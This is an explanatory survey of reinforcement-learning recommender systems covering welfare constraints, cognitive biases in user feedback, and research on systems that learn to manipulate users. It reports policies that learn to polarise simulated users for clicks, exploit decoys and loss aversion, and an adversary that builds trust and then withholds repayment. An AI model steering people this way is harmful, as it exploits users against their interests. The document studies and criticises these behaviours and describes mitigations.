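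The constraint is more robust when engagement changes. At a weight of 1, B beats A by 96 to 95. If a redesign raises A's engagement to 110, the weighted sum switches to A, which still harms users, while the constraint continues to select B. A constraint can also select compromises that no weight would. A policy with engagement of 85 and welfare of +5 loses to B at any weight below 7 and to C at any weight above 5, so it never has the highest weighted sum, but it is the best choice under a welfare floor of 5.

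But under a constraint, welfare above the floor doesn't count, so a policy with engagement of 91 and welfare of +20 would rank below B. The floor also needs a meaningful zero, such as how well off the user would be without the app. A weighted sum doesn't need one, because adding the same amount to every welfare score leaves the ranking unchanged. Ratings from one to five have no natural zero, so a company that uses them with a floor would have to decide which rating counts as harm.

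A Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), connects the two methods. It turns the constraint into a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself:

objective = engagement + λ × (welfare − floor)

Training starts with λ at zero and selects the best policy for that value. It then raises λ if the policy's welfare is below the floor and lowers λ, though never below zero, if welfare is above the floor. Suppose the floor is zero and λ changes by 0.1 for each unit of shortfall or surplus. A wins first, so λ rises to 0.5, and A wins again, so λ rises to 1.0. B wins at that weight, so λ falls to 0.6. After that, λ moves up and down around 0.89, the weight at which A and B tie.

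In this example the process repeats a cycle of nine rounds, using A in four and B in five, instead of settling on B. Average welfare is zero and average engagement is 95.6, higher than B alone could achieve. The constraint holds on average, but users are worse off in the four rounds that use A. If the company divided users between the policies in the same proportions, four ninths of them would always get A. A company that wants to protect everyone has to apply the floor to each policy or each group of users, or fix the weight between 0.89 and 6.

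### Who sets the weight

A company that runs policy A implicitly gives welfare a weight below 0.89, even if nobody there chose a number. Companies that do choose weights mostly use them to trade one kind of engagement against another. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues use a search program to find weights that improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. Their method uses a weighted sum with a constraint, but the constraint protects clicks and saves rather than user welfare.

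Software is also beginning to write the formulas. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to a recommender, test them on live users and revise them. One revised ranking formula raised watch time by 0.071 per cent without breaching the limits on harm to user experience. Those limits matter more when agents search for gains this small, because any harm the limits don't cover can build up over many changes.

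The discount factor is also a choice of values, though engineers usually present it as a technical setting. If each step is a day, a harm that appears after 100 days gets 19 per cent of its full weight at γ = 59/60, and less than 0.003 per cent at γ = 0.9. Maystre and colleagues regarded any discount factor as ad hoc and instead gave each of 60 days equal weight. Their method ignores everything after day 60, but the typical change from rare to frequent visitor in Google's data took 14 weeks (98 days).

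In Spotify's formal model, γ is the chance that a user keeps the account for another day. Discounting future rewards by γ makes sense for a company, which earns nothing from people who have left. But the effects on users can last after they leave. Someone who learns a language from a podcast still speaks it after cancelling the subscription, and someone who leaves with a bad sleeping habit may keep it.

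### What papers mean by satisfaction

Many papers that report better "long-term user satisfaction" measured something else. Wang and colleagues at Google acknowledge that they treat more frequent visits as a sign of a better experience. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), on a short-video platform, lists retention, time in the app, watch time and likes as "user satisfaction metrics". The list contains no survey answers, although one of the paper's baselines was the model that Kuaishou had trained on questionnaires. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, long-term satisfaction is the discounted return of a single session.

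Using visits and minutes to measure user welfare is practical because platforms record them for everyone, while surveys reach few people and simulated users can't answer them. This would be harmless if people always came back to what was good for them, but habit and temptation also bring them back to things that aren't.

In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) used a language model to vary the categories recommended to simulated users, who left sooner if they saw the same category twice in a row. They measured satisfaction by session length and total clicks. On one of the two datasets, sessions with their method lasted 16.4 rounds with 0.64 clicks per round, against 11.0 rounds and 0.80 clicks for a standard algorithm. The longer sessions produced more clicks in total, so the method scored higher on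 satisfaction despite getting fewer clicks per round.

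## Human biases in the feedback the system learns from

People's clicks, ratings and survey answers depend partly on how the system presents an item and what it showed them earlier. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational judgement, such as judging a price by the last price one saw. Biases distort the data, so the system misestimates what people like. The policy can also earn reward by triggering a bias instead of finding something the user likes better.

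### Clicks that don't mean liking

De Pasquale and colleagues describe several ways logged behaviour differs from what people like. Users choose which items to rate, so their ratings are not a fair sample. A missing click may mean only that the system never showed the user the item. Users also pay more attention to items near the top of a list, and their feedback follows other people's opinions.

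Clicks depend on an item's position as well as its appeal. Suppose that 80 per cent of users look at the top item in a list and 20 per cent look at the fifth. Of those who look, 10 per cent click the top item and 30 per cent click the fifth. The top item then gets clicks from 8 per cent of all users and the fifth from 6 per cent, even though the fifth is more appealing. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each item's click rate by the chance that a user looks at its position. To learn those chances, they usually have to show the same items in different positions at random. Timing can bias feedback on notifications in the same way. If a system sends offers only at lunchtime, engineers can't tell from its logs whether users like the offers or just tend to check their phones at lunch.

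*ANCHOR* (2026) uses language-model agents to generate clicks that do not reflect a user's tastes, including misclicks and clicks prompted by curiosity, captions or popularity. These generated clicks are meant to help a recommender discount similar clicks in real data.

Correcting for bias can make a system look worse. In *BPL* (2025), an existing correction method improved predictions of feedback about randomly chosen items but significantly worsened predictions of ordinary feedback. A likely reason is that ordinary feedback contains the same biases as the training data, so a model that has learned those biases predicts it better. A company that tests only on ordinary feedback could therefore reject the model that better predicts what people like.

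### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to judge something by a number one has just seen. Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang tested it in three experiments, published in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*. In one, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it out of 5. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of how much they would like it.

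| Prediction on the screen | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before watching | 2.78 |

The prediction moved ratings about as much when it appeared after the episode as before it. Since a prediction shown afterward came too late to change the experience, this suggests that the anchor affected how people reported their enjoyment more than the enjoyment itself. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap in ratings between high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

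The other experiments used a real recommender and shifted its predictions up or down. Among 197 people who watched television programmes, those who saw a prediction raised by 1.5 points rated programmes 0.52 points higher, relative to the true prediction, than those who saw one lowered by 1.5. Another 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to the displayed prediction raised their ratings by 0.35 points on average. The strength of the effect varied widely, and a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed prediction.

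Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, found a similar effect in 30 people listening to music. A cue that the listener would like the next song raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55 points on a scale from 1 to 9, while a cue that they would dislike it lowered ratings of liked songs by 0.78 points. The negative cues had more influence when they came from a more accurate system, which listeners also trusted more. Anchoring may also affect spending. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, an abstract of a research talk, reports that displayed recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay.

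As Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, anchored ratings then contaminate the data from which the system learns. The average from the joke experiment gives a rough model:

rating = own view + 0.35 × (displayed rating − own view)

If a user would rate an item 3 on their own and the system displays a predicted rating of 4, the user gives 3.35. The prediction was off by 1 point, but the logged error is only 0.65, so a system that displays its predictions looks more accurate than it is.

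In principle, engineers could reverse the formula to estimate a user's own view. For a user who saw 5 and gave 4, the estimate would be about 3.5. But the user's own view is 4 if they ignore anchors, and 2.5 if the anchor moves their rating by 0.6 points for each point between it and their own view. This may be why *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings afterwards works badly. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting ratings.

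A company could also use the formula to inflate ratings. If it always displayed half a point more than the user's last rating of similar items, and the effect didn't fade, the displayed rating would settle 0.77 points above the user's own view and the user's ratings would settle 0.27 points above it. A policy that is rewarded for high ratings and can choose the displayed number would learn to display high numbers, even if nobody planned it.

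### Offers that change how other offers look

The contrast effect makes an item look better or worse depending on what is near it. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a $5 item, which seems cheap beside an $11 item and expensive beside a $1 item. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works over time, in which a shop shows a very expensive item first so that later items look cheap even if they are overpriced.

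A decoy is an option that few people choose but that makes another option look better. Teppan and Felfernig tested decoys with savings accounts in a 2011 workshop paper. One account paid 4.4 per cent and locked the money away for six months. Adding an otherwise identical account that paid 4.3 per cent raised the share of people choosing the first by 12.1 percentage points. Decoys for two other accounts had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

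In a smaller test with real bank products, 34 per cent of people chose a four-year account over a two-year one. When the researchers added a slightly worse four-year account, 50 per cent of those who chose one of the original two accounts picked the four-year one. This evidence is weaker because each group had only about 50 people.

Reinforcement learning can discover decoys that a myopic policy would miss. If a poor offer on Monday makes Tuesday's offer more attractive, training on the return credits Monday's offer for Tuesday's sale, whereas myopic training counts it as a failure. The policy trained on the return therefore learns to send poor offers as decoys.

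### Later payoffs and tired decisions

People often give extra weight to whatever comes soonest. Theocharous and colleagues note that a shopper may prefer an item because it will arrive earlier. A common model of this tendency, called hyperbolic discounting, is

value now = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

With k = 0.1, £15 in ten days is worth £7.50 now, so the user prefers £10 today. Asked 30 days earlier, the same user values the £10 at £2.50 and the £15 at £3.00, so prefers to wait. A constant discount factor like γ never produces this reversal, because each extra day reduces every amount by the same fraction.

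A user's answer depends on when the system asks. A policy trained on acceptances could learn to offer a free month followed by a paid subscription, because users get the benefit immediately and pay later.

Decision fatigue is a decline in the quality of choices after a long series of them. Unlike notification fatigue, it can make people more compliant. Someone choosing the parts of a new laptop may refuse insurance on the second screen and accept it on the twelfth. A system that tests both positions would learn to offer insurance on the twelfth screen, and it would log the acceptance as if the customer had wanted insurance.

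### Gains, losses and prospect theory

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With the estimates they published in 1992, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

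A loss of 100 feels more than twice as strong as a gain of 100 (−129.5 compared with 57.5). A shop can use this difference by moving the customer's reference point. "Get £100 off" presents the discount as a gain, while "Your £100 discount expires tonight" presents it as a loss, although the customer's choice is the same.

The exponent also affects how customers feel about a series of credits or charges, because it makes each additional pound count for less. Two separate £50 credits feel like 62.5 in total, more than one £100 credit, while two separate £50 charges feel like −140.7, worse than one £100 charge. A policy that learned from customers' reactions would therefore tend to split up credits and combine charges, even if its designers knew nothing about prospect theory.

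People also give too much weight to small probabilities. In the 1992 estimates, a 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent. People would then value a 1 per cent chance of £100 about as much as a certain £3.70, though it costs the company only £1 on average.

### Training on a distorted return

Theocharous and colleagues point to research that combines prospect theory with reinforcement learning. The simplest way to do this is to replace each reward r with its prospect-theory value v(r) and train as usual. Another is to apply v to the total at the end, which can change the result. Suppose a user loses £10 in the first week and gains £15 in the second. Applying v to each amount gives −17.1 + 10.8 = −6.2 after rounding, so the policy should avoid the sequence. Applying v to the total, a gain of £5, gives a subjective value of 4.1.

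A system trained to value the total needs the running total in its state, because the effect of the next £10 depends on whether the user is ahead or behind. To use the probability weights as well, the learner has to estimate how likely each possible total is, not just the average return.

Whether a system should maximise the distorted return depends on what the distortion represents. The distress of a loss is real, so there is a case for counting it. The case for counting the probability weights is much weaker, because a policy that did so would replace a certain £3 with a 1 per cent chance of £100, leaving the user £2 worse off on average.

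It seems better to use prospect theory to predict how people will respond, and to base the reward on what they end up with. The policy could then predict that a customer will reject a good offer because it sounds risky, and explain the offer differently. But if the reward were revenue, a policy using the same predictions would learn to sell prize draws.

### An adversary trained on human choices

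A policy can exploit biases that its designers have not identified. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the simulated person toward a target behavior, and tested it on new participants recruited online. An engineer could follow the same steps by building a simulated user from logs, training a policy on it and releasing the policy.

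| Task | Adversary's aim | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two squares, which may pay a reward | Make people prefer one square | 484 | 157 | People picked it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | Cause mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest with a partner for ten rounds | Earn as much as possible | 232 | 209 | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
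| Invest with a partner for ten rounds | Equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | Left a smaller gap than a partner that repaid at random |

In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It rewarded the target square until people were choosing it regularly. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which it predicted people would not choose that square, so that they would not see those rewards.

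In the key-pressing task, the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about individual responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. As a result, people made about two extra mistakes in 350 trials.

In the investment game, the participant received 20 units each round and could send some to the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

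These results show that a policy can learn from records of ordinary behaviour how to steer people, without being given a list of biases. It's unclear from them how far a recommender could steer someone choosing a pension or a film, because the participants had only small sums at stake and the adversary had much more control over outcomes than most recommenders have. On the other hand, a large platform can observe the same person for years.

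The adversary also depended on an accurate model of the learner it was trying to influence. The version trained on human choices got a standard learning algorithm to pick the target square only 55.2 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can lead people into situations missing from the training data, where the model predicts poorly.

Later work has used similar methods to help people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* trains policies that decide what kind of AI assistance, if any, to give someone choosing between exercise plans. The aim is to improve either the accuracy of the decisions or what the person learns.

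*Deep mechanism design* points out that people who know the system learns from their behaviour may also change that behaviour to manipulate its policy. For example, a shopper may abandon a full basket hoping for a discount, and the system may incorrectly interpret this as doubt about the price.

Feedback can still be biased when people delegate their choices to software. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that defaults, recommendations and highlighted options sway the choices of language models. Giving the models examples of human behaviour made their searches for information less extreme in some cases but did little to reduce this sensitivity. If people use such agents to shop, a recommender trained on the purchases could learn to exploit the agents' biases as well as those of the people using them.

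### Correcting a bias or using it

Theocharous and colleagues wanted future recommenders to model cognitive biases in a way that is "win-win for both the marketer and the consumer", and wrote that such systems would be able to "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality". In their example, a person who invests only in familiar shares may avoid a diversified portfolio, so the system mentions friends who hold similar portfolios. This could help someone who is taking too much risk, but a marketer could also use the same message to sell them a fund with high fees.

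Teppan and Felfernig drew on their decoy experiments to explain how a bank could use decoys to shift customers towards its more profitable products. They were also using the same knowledge of how decoys work to develop a filter that would detect a biased set of options and add or remove items to make the choice more objective.

A recommender cannot avoid influencing its users. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, note that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral, because some item has to come first. As originally defined, a nudge helps people make better decisions and leaves them free to choose otherwise. Jesse and Jannach suggest that a recipe site could recommend the unhealthy dishes a user likes while highlighting healthier ones in the list. They also mention airline websites that use similar techniques to sell extras passengers do not need.

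Whether a system corrects or exploits a bias therefore depends mainly on what it is optimized to increase. A system corrects for a bias when it uses its model of the bias to work out what the person would choose under a fairer presentation, and then makes that choice easier. It exploits the bias when it picks the presentation that brings the most sales or clicks, whatever the person would otherwise have chosen. One practical check is whether the intervention would still work if the system explained it. Highlighting a recipe would probably still work with the message "we highlighted this recipe because it is healthier", but few people would be persuaded by "we added this account to make the other one look better".

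This check does not settle every case. The adversary that equalised earnings in the investment game had a fair aim, but it steered people who had not agreed to that aim. A bank might use decoys to promote longer savings terms because it sincerely believes they are good for its customers, but that belief could be wrong, and the bank has a financial interest in holding it.

### Telling a bias from a preference

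A system has to identify a bias before it can correct for it, and behaviour alone seldom provides enough evidence. Someone who takes £10 today instead of £15 in ten days may be impatient in a way they will regret, or may need the money for food. Someone who refuses a gamble may be loss-averse or unable to afford the loss.

Schedl and colleagues tested for the Ikea effect, people's tendency to value something more because they helped make it. Of 88 people who made and played playlists, 48 played their own more often than other people's and 18 did the opposite. They interpret this as the Ikea effect, but people also fill their playlists with songs they like. A recommender that tried to correct for the effect could hide someone's favourite music.

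Experiments that vary only the presentation provide better evidence. If adding an inferior savings account as a decoy changes which of the other accounts people choose, some of them are not choosing on the merits of the accounts alone. But the experiment doesn't show which choice is better for them. The decoy may have misled people into taking the four-year account, or it may have made them notice a good interest rate they had overlooked.

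Asking people later, when they have experienced the result, can help settle this. But people tend to remember their past choices as better than they were, so a survey sent a month after a purchase could make a successful manipulation look like good advice. Behaviour that takes effort, such as cancelling or returning a purchase, is stronger evidence than a survey answer, though people who don't cancel may simply have forgotten to.

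Designers can prevent some biases without deciding what the user really prefers. For example, a site can hide its predicted rating until the user has given their own. In the television experiment, showing the prediction after the episode but before the rating did not reduce the bias.

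## Testing whether the system profits from changing its users

A bias such as anchoring may distort one rating and then wear off. A preference shift is a longer-lasting change in what a user wants, caused by what the system shows. It can be welcome, as when a few well-chosen recordings give someone a taste for opera. But if users with different tastes would generate more reward, a policy can sometimes get more reward by changing users' tastes than by finding what they already like.

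### How changing a user can pay

Suppose a user will see 30 posts, and clicks 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. If the system shows only left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose also that right-wing posts provoke this user into stronger left-wing views, so that after seeing eight of them the user clicks 75 per cent of left-wing posts. If the system shows eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones, it gets an average of 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

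A myopic policy would never start with the right-wing posts, because a left-wing post always has a better chance of a click. A policy trained on total clicks would start with the right-wing posts whenever the user was going to see at least 15 posts. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting polarised users, because the reward counts clicks and the user's views affect how many clicks there are.

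Myopic policies can shift tastes too. If people grow more interested in whatever they see, a policy that always shows the topic with the most clicks will narrow their interests. It won't give up clicks today to bring that change about, so the change is a side effect, but it isn't necessarily smaller than the change a far-sighted policy would cause.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulated a case much like this one. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users keener on their own side. The recommender used Q-learning, which learns action values. Its state held only the number of posts it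 had shown from each source and the number clicked, so it had no direct information about anyone's opinions.

With left-wing users, the trained policy spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and then mostly left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing posts did not change the centrist's tastes, and the policy showed that user centrist posts. The same pattern appeared with four partisan users that the policy was not trained on.

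Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, which they define as learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' tastes. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on tastes. Engineers can test for this in a simulator by training the policy twice, with and without that effect, and comparing the results. A difference doesn't prove harm, because a policy that started newcomers on easy jazz so that they would later enjoy more difficult jazz would also count as exploiting tampering.

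A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising policy when a safer one did about as well. But the comparison suggests that, in this simulation, a company could have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward.

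The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's own. The experiment therefore shows that a standard algorithm can find a profitable way to change users if one exists, but not how often one exists on a real platform.

### Why a short horizon may not be enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting the discount factor to zero can fail to remove a system's incentive to change its users, even though a myopic policy gains nothing from future clicks. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance, and it is revealed if the learner would find that behaviour with enough training. Making a learner myopic is meant to keep an incentive hidden even though it is present.

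The test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. A properly myopic learner should still defect every time, and basic myopic learners did.

The result changed with population-based training. This method runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so they spread, even though each copy learned only from its immediate reward. Companies may select in a similar way when they test several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keep the one with the most engagement.

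Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, settling into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after a previous cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperation.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made click predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until only one type was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a less accurate recommender may pass a test that a more accurate one would fail.

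Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that any change a learner made would benefit a different one. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Predicting a shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a policy would change users before anyone deploys it. Their procedure starts with logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. A choice from a list of ten celebrity videos may mean that the user likes celebrities or only that there was nothing else to pick. To separate tastes from the available options, the method assumes a formula for how people choose:

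chance of choosing an item ∝ exp(β × value of the item to the user)

If two items are worth 2 and 1, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98 per cent of the time. The method needs the right formula, which nobody knows for real people. In the experiments, a somewhat wrong formula still gave usable estimates, and a company could detect the errors because they made predictions of users' choices worse.

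The next step is to train a neural network on the logs. Given a user's history, it estimates the user's current tastes, and the formula converts those tastes into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. The network also learns how tastes tend to change after different recommendations, provided the logs come from policies varied enough to show those changes.

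The researchers can then simulate a new policy. The policy produces a list, the network predicts what the user would choose, and the simulation adds that choice to the user's history before the next round. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of the user's tastes under the new policy. As with simulators in general, the forecast is least reliable when the new policy leads users into situations that are rare in the logs.

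To judge the forecast, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", which are changes that they are willing to trust. One version of a safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations. The distance from a safe shift is

sum over time of (value of the chosen item to the user's tastes under the policy − its value to the user's tastes under the safe shift)

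If a user now gets 5 units of value from a video that would have been worth 1 to them under their initial tastes, the video adds 4 to the distance. This measure covers only items the user chose under the policy, so it might miss someone who lost an interest in jazz because the system never showed them any.

Finally, the researchers add the safe-shift values to the training objective:

engagement + ν₁ × value to initial tastes + ν₂ × value to random-feed tastes

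The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) determine how strongly training discourages other shifts. The experiments set both to 1, which assumes all three terms matter equally.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they held certain tastes, so moving them towards those tastes raised engagement. The table shows the results for policies trained directly on these users.

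| Policy | Engagement | Value to initial tastes | Value to random-feed tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, yet the reinforcement-learning policy lost 30 per cent of its engagement and ended up with less than the ordinary myopic policy.

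A company would have to train and evaluate its policies on the learned model of users, not on real users. When the researchers did this, the model still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised policy was close (15.15 against 15.52). The model therefore underestimated the harm from the policy that most needed checking, and a company that required a total of at least 5 would have released that policy.

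### No feed is neutral

Measuring a shift in a user's preferences requires a baseline, which is what the user would have wanted without the system. The simplest baseline is the user's initial tastes, but people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the system. A system that relied on that person's old tastes would keep showing them very little political content.

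Using a random feed as the baseline allows for changes in users' tastes, but the feed also influences those tastes. If most of a site's videos are about football, a random feed will mostly show football. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained policies. The researchers describe the ideal baseline as how tastes would develop if the user knew about all the available content and could process it. They use the random feed because nobody can collect data on such a user.

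The existing recommender may also have influenced users before anyone measures their "initial" tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a user's later choices to estimate what they wanted when they joined the platform, then simulating a different policy from that point. This adds another layer of estimates and can't remove the recommender's effect on what people create. If writers have learned to produce angry posts because those did well, even a random or chronological feed will contain more anger than it would have otherwise.

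### Removing the reason to change tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid having to say which changes are good. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's preferences are an example. Their method gives the system no credit for reward that it earns by changing the delicate part:

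objective = expected return if the system takes the action, but the user's tastes develop as they would have after a default action

In the example of the 30 posts, the simplest version holds the user's tastes where they started. In training, showing eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones therefore earns 0.8 + (22 × 0.4) = 9.6 clicks, against 12 for showing left-wing posts throughout, so provoking the user brings no gain. Unlike a penalty on change, this method doesn't reward the system for keeping tastes still, and the policy can respond if the user's views change for some other reason.

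Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot carrying out an errand on a riverside path. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A learner with the path-specific objective takes the long way unless the person has already ended up in the river by accident.

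The designers still have to choose a default for how tastes develop. They can simulate tastes under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how tastes usually change, or hold them fixed. Experiments alone can't measure effects more than one step ahead, because nobody can observe a user who saw a post but whose tastes developed as if they hadn't. Estimating those effects therefore requires a simulator or further assumptions.

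Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Each default reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But considerable drift remained, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests.

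The method protects users only if their tastes are "stable", meaning that a system with no reason to change them is unlikely to do so harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. The assumption fails if the posts that a user finds most interesting are also radicalising, because the system would show those posts even if it were only seeking immediate clicks.

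### Asking which changes users want

None of these methods distinguishes a change that the user welcomes from one that they would resent. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that to tell them apart, a system has to learn from users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them, so a recipe site that gradually changed this taste would be helping. A penalty on preference shifts would discourage the site from making that change.

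Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user's tastes should ask for consent first. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content beforehand. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone it had classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say whether they recognised that taste or whether the inference came from one weekend's unusual viewing.

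Asking for consent still requires forecasts like those of Carroll and colleagues, because the system can't describe a change it hasn't predicted. It's also hard for users to judge a change in advance. A user might accept "more political content" without expecting to become angrier with their relatives. Ashton and Franklin themselves warn that a system could change users' meta-preferences first and then get them to agree to the other changes. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't settle how easily a recommender could change them.

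### What feeds have done to real opinions

The simulations assume that recommendations change people, so only studies of real users can show how large the effect is. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a model but takes its parameters from experiments on people. Most of the direct evidence concerns political opinions, which are only one kind of preference.

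*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers altered YouTube's recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. Participants watched videos on a custom-built site for 23 minutes on average and then answered surveys about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The altered recommendations had little effect on their political opinions.

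This is good evidence against the idea that an ordinary viewing session radicalises people, but weaker evidence against small effects that build up over months. An earlier version of the study, Liu, Baum and colleagues' *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), cautions that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. An experiment with 2,250 people in two equal groups has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and would usually miss a difference half that size.

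Longer experiments on Meta's platforms, published in 2023, also found little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that a large cut in how much users saw from politically like-minded sources also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts. It concludes that these sources are not polarising. Milli and colleagues cite another 2023 experiment, in which changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between parties after two weeks to three months. In their own audit, tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm left users feeling warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other, but the researchers measured this immediately after each tweet.

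The seven-week experiment on X is the main evidence of a more lasting change. Gauthier and colleagues found that moving users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Moving users the other way had little effect on their views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Party allegiance did not detectably change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may change more slowly than opinions on current issues.

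The result also adds to the baseline problem. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts that the user follows, and the algorithm influenced which accounts those are, so the feed is not a neutral comparison. Researchers who only switched the algorithm off would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that it had never had one.

The studies differ in platform, length and the content each algorithm promoted, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that changing the political slant of what people see often has little effect, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable short-term effect.

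None of these experiments tests whether a system profits from changing its users. A system profits this way only if its recommendations change what people want, that change raises later reward, and the system learns the connection during training. The X experiment supports the first condition. Engagement also rose, but it might have risen just as much if nobody's opinions had changed.

Users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less once they notice their opinions drifting too far from where they began. At each step, a user's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original view, their friends' views and, if they clicked, the recommendation.

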